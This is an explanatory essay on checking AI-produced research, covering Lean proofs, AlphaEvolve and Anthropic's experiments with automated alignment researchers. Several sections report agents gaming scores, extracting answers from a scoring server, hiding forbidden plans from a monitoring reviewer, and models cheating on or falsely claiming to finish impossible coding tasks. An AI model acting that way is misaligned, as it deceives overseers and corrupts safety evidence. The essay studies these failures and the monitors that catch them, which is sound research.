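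A Lean proof may not verify the argument in the paper that comes with it. AI systems often write an argument in ordinary mathematical prose and then translate it into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the translation can produce a valid Lean proof by changing the argument. One of their examples is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, where they found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This mismatch does not by itself cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, but a student who learns the written argument may be learning one that nobody has verified.

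Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice.

Some critics object to accepting proofs that nobody understands. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, who wrote *Proofs and Prompts*, believes results that Lean has verified but regards doing so as basically an appeal to authority. This authority is unusually open, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check using a kernel of their choice. De Toffoli and Duede's objection is stronger as a point about what mathematics is for. The check is enough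 for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but adapting the proof's method to a new problem requires understanding the proof.

### What a theorem implies

We can also know that a theorem is true without knowing what to do about it. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture mattered partly because of the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. In its textbook form, the method moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope. The disproof means that this version must sometimes take an impractically long route, whatever rule it uses to choose the next edge. But Huiberts expects little practical effect. Working software uses tricks such as slightly perturbing the constraints, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that versions of the method with such perturbations run in polynomial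 time.

Misjudging what a theorem implies can be more dangerous in cryptography. In November 2026 Anthropic shared machine-checked results about lattices, the grids of points used in several encryption and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. The main result was a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. Two of the US government's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with such structure, so a reader might reasonably have concluded that the standards were broken.

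A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), concluded that they were not. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack would need vastly more computation against these standards than previously known attacks, which are themselves far from practical. The new attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows roughly like 2^((log n)^c), where n is the problem size and c is a constant. This eventually grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^(0.3n), but it may be larger at the sizes people use. The table compares the two, with constants chosen only for illustration.

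| Problem size n | Steps for an exponential attack, 2^(0.3n) | Steps for a quasi-polynomial attack, 2^((log₂ n)³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^307 | 2^1,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^1,229 | 2^1,728 |
| 16,384 | 2^4,915 | 2^2,744 |

CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack, but could not say whether the improvements would threaten the standards. It recommended that organisations continue moving to the new systems, choose the highest security level they can support and make each component easy to replace. Delay would leave them dependent on older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their models had found unrelated weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, and that the new standards do not have these weaknesses. An organisation that had abandoned its move because of the lattice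 attack would therefore have kept the more vulnerable system.

### Programs with automatic scores

Computers can also check many programs by running them and measuring the result. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, relies on such checks to search for better algorithms. A user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate. Language models propose changes to the code, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Even if most changes are useless, discarding them takes no human effort.

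When a score measures the goal itself, a good score shows that the goal has been met. Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaEvolve reports that the system made a routine used to train the company's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The engineers wanted a faster routine and measured its speed directly, so they didn't need a proxy.

A faster program also has to give the right answers, and tests can cover only some of the possible inputs. When AlphaEvolve sped up another routine by 32%, it compared the new code's output with the original's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. A formal proof could replace that last step, but someone would first have to state precisely what the program should do.

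Some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are just as easy to confirm. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice. Anyone can verify this by expanding the formulas and comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication. Using fewer multiplications does not necessarily make the method faster on a real computer, which also spends time on additions and moving data.

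A score from a simulator needs a further check. AlphaEvolve used a simulator based on past workloads to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google then put the rule into service and found that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google could make this check quickly because it owned the machines and could observe them directly.

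A new catalyst is harder to check. A program can score each candidate by calculating how strongly its surface should bind the reacting molecules, but the calculation may be wrong. The candidate might also break down in use or be impossible to make. The chemist therefore still needs to test the best-scoring candidate in the laboratory.

A longer search makes the best score more misleading. In the bell-curve model used earlier for drug screening, with a correlation of 0.5 between score and performance, the top score among 1,000 candidates will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, but that candidate's expected performance will be only 1.6 above average. With a million candidates, the top score rises to about 4.9 and the expected performance to 2.4, so the gap grows from 1.6 to about 2.4. The search may also favor candidates that score well because of flaws in the scoring program,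 a problem that also arises when AI agents do alignment research. Even without such flaws, the chemist should expect the winning catalyst to perform worse than its score suggests, and can find out how much worse only by making it.

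## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents searched for better alignment methods, guided by an automatic score. These agents, called automated alignment researchers, propose experiments, run them, analyse the results and decide what to try next. Both teams chose problems that a computer could score quickly, so the experiments show how far agents can get when checking takes little human effort, but they also show how much a good score can leave out.

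### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than they are. Researchers can't yet experiment on that situation, so they study a substitute called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported an experiment with a teacher about an eighth the size of its student. For each pair of chatbot replies, the teacher labelled one as better, often wrongly. A student that merely copies such labels ends up no better than its teacher, but one that uses them to bring out knowledge it already has can do much better.

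The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

Each term is an accuracy on test questions, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 79.4% has recovered 19.4 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.97. A student with a PGR of 0.23 would score 64.6%.

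Wen and colleagues ran nine agents in parallel, all based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and could submit answers to a server that returned a PGR. The agents shared findings and code. Within five days they reached a PGR of 0.97, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days on the same problem and reached 0.23.

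That comparison favours the agents, because the two researchers were tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. A human team trying to beat 0.23 with the same freedom would probably have succeeded, though perhaps not in five days.

Several of the agents' methods were simple. One kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the student already grouped similar examples, and scored 0.75. Another estimated the probability that each of the teacher's labels was correct, given the student's predictions before training, then trained on the corrected labels and scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues say they needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' solutions than they would have needed to invent them.

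The starting directions mattered a great deal. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, describes a run without them in which the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. Prescribing a fixed workflow also hurt performance, because it stopped agents from trying a small experiment before committing to a large one.

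### Transfer to other data and to a production model

The agents had improved their methods on one dataset of chat replies. To test whether the methods worked elsewhere, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and programming, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods.

| Test | First method | Second method |
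|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | PGR of 0.94 | PGR of 0.75 |
| Programming | PGR of 0.47 | Worse than the weak teacher |

The first method did well, since even its 0.47 on programming was about double the best human-tuned result. The second relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much worse for code than for mathematics. A user could not have predicted this from the second method's chat score.

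Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's systems for training commercial models. The result improved by 0.5 points, within the range of random variation. They attribute the failure to the method's main signal, the student model's own preference between replies. In this setting, that preference was too weak to correct many labels, at least when measured in the simple way they used.

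The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the effect had "vanished" in production. That overstates the evidence, which is one early trial of one method. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had scored 0.78. Nobody has published a production trial of the method that scored 0.97. Still, the only attempt to use an idea from this experiment on a commercial model produced no measurable benefit, although a reader who saw only the PGR would have expected one.

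### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data that revealed many answers, so the student no longer needed its teacher. Others trained many versions of a model and kept the one that scored highest by chance, or extracted answers from the scoring server. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the data hard to exploit, but none of them predicted these tricks. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others.

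Two obvious remedies did not help much. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of research, which would have left the agents with almost no feedback. Under more practical limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully but cheated in the same ways. Testing on different questions also failed to expose some of the tricks. The programming test, for example, included harder problems than the training data but contained the same revealing patterns, so passing it was little evidence that the agents had not exploited them.

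Anthropic says its researchers detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. Wen and colleagues also ran the main search on the chat data because those were the hardest to exploit. The best method was developed on other data but still did well on mathematics, which is further evidence that it did more than exploit the test. But the agents could check the test score as often as they liked, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high even without cheating.

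### Ten alignment failures

The August experiment used a stricter design. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each behaviour, the team chose three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed.

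The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which punishes a method that neglects any one benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on three benchmarks and 5% on the fourth, the ordinary average is 61% but the geometric mean is

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05)^(1/4) = 0.40.

If it makes no progress on the fourth, the score is zero.

Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Before training anything, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the system froze the text so that the agent could not revise its reasoning afterwards. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor and handed it to a separate evaluator, without ever seeing the test questions.

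The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Chen and colleagues then tested the methods in three more ways. On a benchmark hidden from the agents, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The third test used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and tries to draw out the bad behaviour over several turns, and another grades the result. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in nearly every comparison.

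Some of these tests are more demanding than others. The hidden test for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in a document, used an agent with tools instead of plain text. For power seeking, the hidden test was new games from a benchmark the agents had already been optimising. The team also used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods before running the audits and trying larger models, so only the Petri audits played no part in selection. Claude models did the research, monitored it, conducted the audits and graded them, so their errors may not be independent.

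### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods for the same benchmarks. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen's team implemented the ideas and scored them by the same rules, giving zero to any method that damaged the model's general abilities. The table gives the results plotted in Chen and colleagues' report.

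| Alignment failure | Methods the agents tried | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Human ideas | Gap closed by the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 6 | 51% |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | 3 | 2% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | 7 | 10% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | 4 | 12% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 1 | 0% |
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | 5 | 0% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 4 | 0% |

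The agents outperformed the human researchers on every alignment failure, but the humans had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. This was a severe disadvantage because the score was a geometric mean, so an idea that improved three benchmarks and left the fourth unchanged scored zero. An agent could see the problem and fix it in the next attempt, while a human researcher never learned why the idea had scored zero. The rule about general abilities put the humans at a similar disadvantage. Without it, the best human idea would have closed 68% of the gap on deception, 23% on power seeking and 15% on prompt injection.

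Teams of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. On jailbreaks they took 14.5 hours, even though the best human idea had closed only 10% of the gap. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that an agent's first idea is better than an expert's. The agents had an advantage because they could try about 150 ideas and learn from each.

Picking the best of 150 scores also inflates the result, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, roughly what four benchmarks of 200 questions each would produce. The highest score would then be about 8 points too high on average. A bias of that size would matter for sycophancy, where the agents led by 14 points, but could not explain the gap on prompt injection.

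For deception, Anthropic's summary gives a comparison more favorable to the agents, with 85% for the agents and 20% for the researchers. The 85% is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. Comparing the agents' best method with the researchers' best idea gives 82% against 51%.

The agents' advantage is clearer on cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so a team of five working for 48 hours costs up to $960, plus the cost of processors. Chen and colleagues paid $150 an hour for human work, so an idea that takes a person eight hours costs $1,200.

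Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs that began with one of the submitted human ideas scored similarly to 30 that did not. In a separate test on jailbreaks, they gave each agent in a team a different human idea, but the agents converged on one family of methods within about 20 attempts. These results seem to conflict with the April experiment, where different starting directions helped considerably. The August agents began by reading a shared survey of the literature, which may have supplied the variety that the earlier agents lacked, but nobody has tested that explanation.

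### How far the benchmark scores can be trusted

The strongest evidence for using several benchmarks is that methods optimised on only one transferred poorly to others. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, and the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks that the team had not optimised, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each optimising a different benchmark. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, but on average their best methods barely changed the scores on the others.

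In each of these runs, the agents had learned to pass a test, and anyone who saw only that test's score would have believed the agents had fixed the failure. A hurried company with one convenient measure of a problem might do something close to the single-benchmark runs.

Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. For two failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from the bottom, middle and top of the agents' rankings and audited each with Petri, which gives scores from 1 (safest) to 10 (worst).

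| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking already achieved most of the improvement. For deception, the winner did no better in the audit than a middling method, although the agents had spent many hours getting from that method to the winner. The winner closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks but only about 28% of the distance to a perfect audit score. For prompt injection, the winner closed 79% on the benchmarks and 86% in the audit. The scales are not equivalent, since an audit counts the worst moment in a conversation, but the deception result is a reason not to read "82% of the gap closed" as "82% less deceptive".

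Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because eight methods are too few to show whether the gains stop. One would expect this pattern from a long search against an imperfect proxy, as with the catalysts.

The check on general abilities was also fairly loose. It tested knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to follow precise instructions, and rejected a method only if a score fell by more than chance could easily explain. With 200 to 300 questions per test, the drop had to be about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was small enough to pass, but if the results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only once in 1,024 times. Some of the methods started from the same model, so the results are not fully independent, but the training very probably did some harm.

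*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a version of the paper with a narrower title, drops the word "reliably" and claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general abilities. Both changes make the claims match the data more closely.

### Cheating in the second experiment

After each run, a monitoring model searched the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating. It found attempts to cheat behind 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents made their training data imitate a benchmark's format or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

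The true number could be higher, because a monitor can miss cheating. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, measured how well current models find cheating in records of AI research. The team, from Meta and several universities, collected 169 records with known cheating, some from a task based on Wen and colleagues' experiment. In the typical record, one command out of 264 was a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of cheating commands it found with the share of commands it flagged that were cheating.

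That is harder than deciding whether a record contains any cheating, and in most of the records the team had inserted the cheating themselves. The score therefore can't be used to estimate what Chen and colleagues missed. Li and colleagues also noticed that agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, which fits the low rate in August. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and often wrote down what they were doing, so a future agent that hid its intentions would be much harder to catch.

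### What the safeguards added and what they cost

| Feature | April experiment | August experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents optimised | PGR on one chat dataset | Three to five benchmarks for each failure |
| What they submitted | Answers to the test questions | A trained model |
| Check before scoring | None on the method | A monitoring model had to approve the code |
| Later tests | Mathematics, programming, one production trial | Hidden benchmark, audits, larger models |
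| Human comparison | Two researchers tuning existing methods for seven days | 28 researchers with no chance to iterate |

Asking for a trained model instead of a list of answers was probably the most effective change for the effort it took. It prevented tricks that depended on working out the answers to particular test questions, because the agents no longer handled those questions. The hidden benchmark also needed little more than a second user account on the computer, once somebody had found suitable questions. The code monitor's effect is harder to assess because nobody ran the experiment without it.

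In a larger trial, twelve agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to do better on ten safety problems at once. A check rejected versions that refused too many harmless requests. The highest-scoring version closed far more of the safety gap than the best accepted one, with an overall score of 48 against 22, but it refused more harmless requests and failed the check. Every version that scored between the two also failed. Without the check, a less helpful model would have been selected and reported as a large advance in safety.

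Building the tests took careful human work. For every candidate benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand. They also confirmed that the target model had room to improve but wasn't so bad that it might lack the ability. Each of the ten failures had three to five benchmarks plus a hidden one, for a total of 40 to 60. At 50 items per benchmark, that makes 2,000 to 3,000 items, which would take 67 to 100 hours to read at two minutes each. This estimate excludes any candidates they rejected and the much greater work of creating the public benchmarks.

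Automatic scoring is attractive because the work of building the tests does not grow with the number of methods. Once the tests existed, the agents could use them 1,601 times. But the tests become less useful over time, because the questions will be too easy for stronger models, and a high score from a method tuned to pass them may no longer indicate much about the behaviour people care about.

### A second trial on a production model

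Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on a commercial model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

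This is more encouraging than the 0.5 points in April, and it resembles how a company might use such agents, with an existing model helping to train a stronger successor. But it is weaker evidence than the main August experiment, because Petri supplied both the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise and the final measure of success. The 65% is therefore biased upward, like any best result from a long search. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive the extensive further training that commercial models receive.

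Anthropic calls the winning recipe roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual alignment training, but the two had different goals. The usual training has to prepare a model for everything its users might do, while Sonnet 5 had to improve ten measured behaviours.

### Designing evaluations

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without exploiting flaws. Their own experience supports this. Nine agents ran more experiments in five days than two people could have, but the researchers still had to work out which scores were genuine. Similarly, the A-Lab's robots made samples faster than chemists could identify them.

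Africa (2026) made a related argument a month earlier in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* Africa argues that AI is quickly taking over technical execution, and that the scarce skill is turning a vague worry into a precise question and judging whether the question captures the worry. On this view, a good benchmark comes late in the process, after someone has decided what is worth measuring.

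Li and colleagues tested whether agents can design good evaluations themselves, which would soon remove the bottleneck. They asked an agent based on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build benchmarks for AI research agents. The agent wrote ten tasks, watched other models attempt them, received criticism from an AI reviewer, and revised the tasks over ten rounds. Working alone, it produced a benchmark that was too easy to distinguish strong models from one another, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 98 out of 100. Its first three versions also failed the reviewer's validity checks.

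Human direction helped the agent build harder benchmarks when it was specific. One benchmark tested whether a model could judge if an author's reply to a reviewer resolved the criticism. Opus 5 scored 83 on the version built from a researcher's one-sentence description of the goal, and 66 on the version for which a researcher wrote detailed instructions and chose the source material. In another case, the agent had stopped making progress, so the team split the run in two and gave one half three pieces of advice about how to construct the tasks. Muse Spark itself scored 64 on the benchmark built with the advice and 88 on the one built without it.

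These results support Wen and colleagues' claim, with some reservations. The unaided condition was a single run. Muse Spark also judged whether its own benchmarks were valid, and a harder benchmark isn't necessarily better. The detailed condition changed both the instructions and the source material, so either could explain the improvement. Li and colleagues favour research in which people and AI work together, so they may be inclined to find a role for people, but they expect the result to change as models improve.

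Their study tested the claim about evaluations but did not try to repeat either of Anthropic's main results. Both experiments came from the same company's fellowship programme and share two authors, so an outside replication would be valuable. It would also be fairly affordable, since both teams have published their code and the April search cost about $18,000.

Better benchmarks would still leave some problems out of reach. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure may be so new or rare that nobody has written a test for it, so the agents have nothing to optimise. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. Five agents could try 150 methods in two days partly because each method took half an hour to train. If training and testing one method took two days, the same search would take 60 days, and a company in a hurry might settle for a shorter test that missed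 the failure. Some alignment research has no agreed measure of success, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents' mistakes there could go unnoticed.

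## Arguments about alignment research that no experiment can score

The agents in Anthropic's two experiments worked towards scores that people had built. Someone still has to decide whether a model with good scores is safe to use, and no dataset contains the answer. Benchmarks also can't show which dangers are worth looking for, or whether a new theory of how models come to deceive people is right. Researchers disagree about how much of this work AI could take over, mainly because they disagree about how well people could check it.

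### Whether checking is easier than producing

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can choose between phones they couldn't build. A programmer may overlook a bug in a large program but can confirm it quickly once someone points out the faulty line and an input that triggers it. Leike thought that academic research, including alignment research, is also easier to evaluate than to produce.

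If so, people could extend their supervision in steps. They would start with work they can judge unaided and use it to train an AI assistant that looks for flaws. With the assistant's help, they could judge harder work and train a better assistant on that. Leike expected even one such step to be very useful, because it would cover all alignment research whose flaws people can recognise once someone points them out.

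In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases a plan on the narrower claim that much alignment research resembles biology or physics, because people can test it by experiment or check it by formal proof. Experts in those fields have a good record of eventually agreeing on what is right. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can inspect and alter any part of a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

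Carlsmith worries more about what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include a new definition of agency, an account of how an AI system might cause a disaster, and an overall argument that a system is safe. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense because it made predictions that others could test. Philosophers and people who forecast the distant future have no such tests, and their disagreements tend to last.

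Carlsmith would therefore automate the testable research first, then have AI researchers run many experiments on how to evaluate the rest. The aim is to match the best human alignment researchers, which should be much easier than supervising a system far more intelligent than any person. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this needs no major conceptual advance, much as engineers might build an AI that can do physics without doing much physics themselves.

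Anthropic's August experiment gives some support to the first half of this plan, since agents reduced alignment failures that people could measure. Nobody has tried the second half. Carlsmith also concedes that deciding whether to trust the first AI researchers is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. The plan therefore requires at least one judgement near its start that no experiment can score.

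### Flaws that nobody points out

Leike mentioned some exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than producing it. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and scribbling a signature is easier than telling whether it is genuine. Some readers of Carlsmith's essay raised an objection that applies much more widely. A person can usually confirm a gap that an AI reviewer reports in an argument, but when the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the person cannot tell whether the argument is sound or the reviewer missed a gap.

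Leike's example of a buggy program has the same weakness, as he acknowledged. Suppose an argument has three serious flaws and an AI reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It will find all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Otherwise, a user who corrects every flaw it reports will still have a flawed argument.

Experiments do not remove this difficulty, because someone has to notice when an experiment measures the wrong thing, as with the robot Adam's probable mistake about a yeast gene.

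Carlsmith replies that a mistaken interpretation of an experiment usually implies further predictions that other experiments can test. He also points out that this problem affects all of science. Companies that want AI to cure diseases or design better models need it to notice what is missing from an argument, so they have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. This is a good answer for research in which experiments can continue but, as Carlsmith accepts, a weaker one for safety decisions. A company that follows bad advice about training can usually start again, but it may not discover a flaw in its safety argument for a system until that system has done harm.

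People also know less about an AI author than about a human one. Carlsmith compares the problem to a detective judging an alibi. The detective believes a detailed, consistent story partly because most people would struggle to invent one, but the same story from a superintelligent suspect would be very weak evidence. Similarly, a scientist who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. Without such evidence about an AI system's motives, readers have to rely more on the paper itself.

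### Hard-to-supervise tasks

The most detailed case for pessimism is *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. They argue that AIs doing alignment research could lead people to trust a dangerous system even without deliberately sabotaging the work.

Their argument depends on what they call hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A task can lack clear criteria without being hard to supervise. For example, nobody can write down an exact rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, but people judge this reliably. By contrast, experts deciding what an honesty test on a small model implies about a much more capable one might all make the same mistake, and asking more experts would then only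 make the wrong answer look better supported.

Most 19th-century physicists, for example, believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, despite having no good evidence for it. The field recovered because experiments, starting with Michelson and Morley's in 1887, contradicted the idea and Einstein's theory later made it unnecessary. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects its mistakes this way, but correcting this one took decades, and the process works less well in fields such as psychology where hypotheses are harder to test.

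They are most concerned about the overall safety assessment, which uses many pieces of evidence to estimate how likely an AI system is to be dangerously misaligned. In the plan they criticise, each generation of AI helps assess the next, which then joins the research if it passes. A mistake about one generation could corrupt the evidence about every later one. Even if mistakes were independent and each assessment had only a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, ten assessments would have an 18% chance of at least one such mistake.

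### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch, partly because developers train models to produce work that people approve of. This training discourages only the errors that reviewers notice. In the Stanford experiments on research ideas, reviewers preferred the AI proposals until other researchers had carried them out. This fits the training explanation, but the experiments did not test it.

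AI agents may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. An agent might save a test for hidden motives in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Few human researchers would do that, and a reviewer who read only the results would not see the file name. An agent could also leave subtler hints, because language models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from clues that people overlook.

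Agents can also write papers faster than people can read them, and hurried reviewers miss more errors. Eventually the arguments may be too hard for people to understand. Mathematicians can accept a proof they do not understand because Lean has checked it, but no comparable program can check an argument about what a model is trying to do.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests as evidence that current models already produce misleading work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But the developers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. The tests show that models sometimes mislead people on hard tasks, but they don't measure how often models would fool an expert when the answer is unknown.

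Bowkis and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect errors in AI-written alignment research to be harder to find than errors in comparable human work. But nobody has yet measured whether reviewers miss more of them, and the difference could be anything from trivial to disastrous. AI research is also easier to review in some ways, because agents can keep complete logs and a sceptic can run the same agent again with different instructions, which is impossible with a human scientist.

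### Correct studies and a wrong conclusion

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is correct. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. Ten studies then look for signs of danger and find none. A safe model would always pass such a study, and a dangerous one would pass half the time, so each pass halves the odds that the model is dangerous. If the studies are independent, the final odds are

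(1/4) × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/4,096,

which is a chance of about 0.02%.

Now suppose that all ten studies rest on one assumption, so that a dangerous model which passes one will pass them all. Together they then halve the odds only once, to 1 to 8, and the chance that the model is dangerous is still 11%. The assessor would have the same ten favourable papers in both cases, but the risk would be about 450 times higher in the second.

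Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. Let q be the chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and suppose that a dangerous model would then pass every study. If the assumption is right, the studies are independent. After ten passes, the odds are

(1/4) × (q + (1 − q)/2¹⁰).

| Chance that the shared assumption is wrong (q) | Chance that the model is dangerous after ten passes |
|---|---|
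| 0% (independent studies) | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.27% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 11% |

With q at 10%, another 90 studies of the same kind would lower the risk only from 2.46% to 2.44%, whereas one piece of research that reduced q to 1% would lower it to 0.27%. An assessor should therefore test the assumption instead of collecting more similar results. AI agents make it tempting to keep collecting, because they can easily produce another 90 similar studies.

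Bowkis and colleagues give the persona selection model as an example of a shared assumption. This theory explains an AI assistant's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. If ten papers rely on it and it is wrong, all ten may be wrong. An assessor could notice that the papers share a theory, but it is harder to notice a bias that several agents have acquired from the same training data, or one that all the human reviewers share. A shared assumption can also suddenly become false. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed models could not do so becomes unreliable.

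Relying on a few key studies would make such overlaps easier to see. But if an AI agent chooses those studies, the assessor has to trust its choice, and choosing them is another task that is hard to supervise.

### Tests that are unsafe to run

An assessor could avoid much of this reasoning by observing how the system behaves when it has real power. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin (2026), who also works on alignment at AISI, explains why that may not be possible and describes a trade-off between direct tests and safe ones. For example, giving a new drug to patients is a direct test but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but less informative.

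Researchers trying to make AI more capable can often find tests that are fairly safe and fairly direct. They can see whether an idea improves a benchmark score, and later whether the product makes money. A failure may be expensive or lead to a lawsuit, but the company can learn from it and try again. For alignment, the most direct test would be to release a superintelligent system that might be misaligned and see whether it caused a catastrophe. Griffin thinks that whether automated alignment research can keep up depends largely on finding safer tests that are still reasonably direct.

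Griffin contributed to Bowkis and colleagues' paper, so the two arguments should not count as independent opinions. But they explain different things, since people could have excellent judgement and still be unable to run the decisive test safely.

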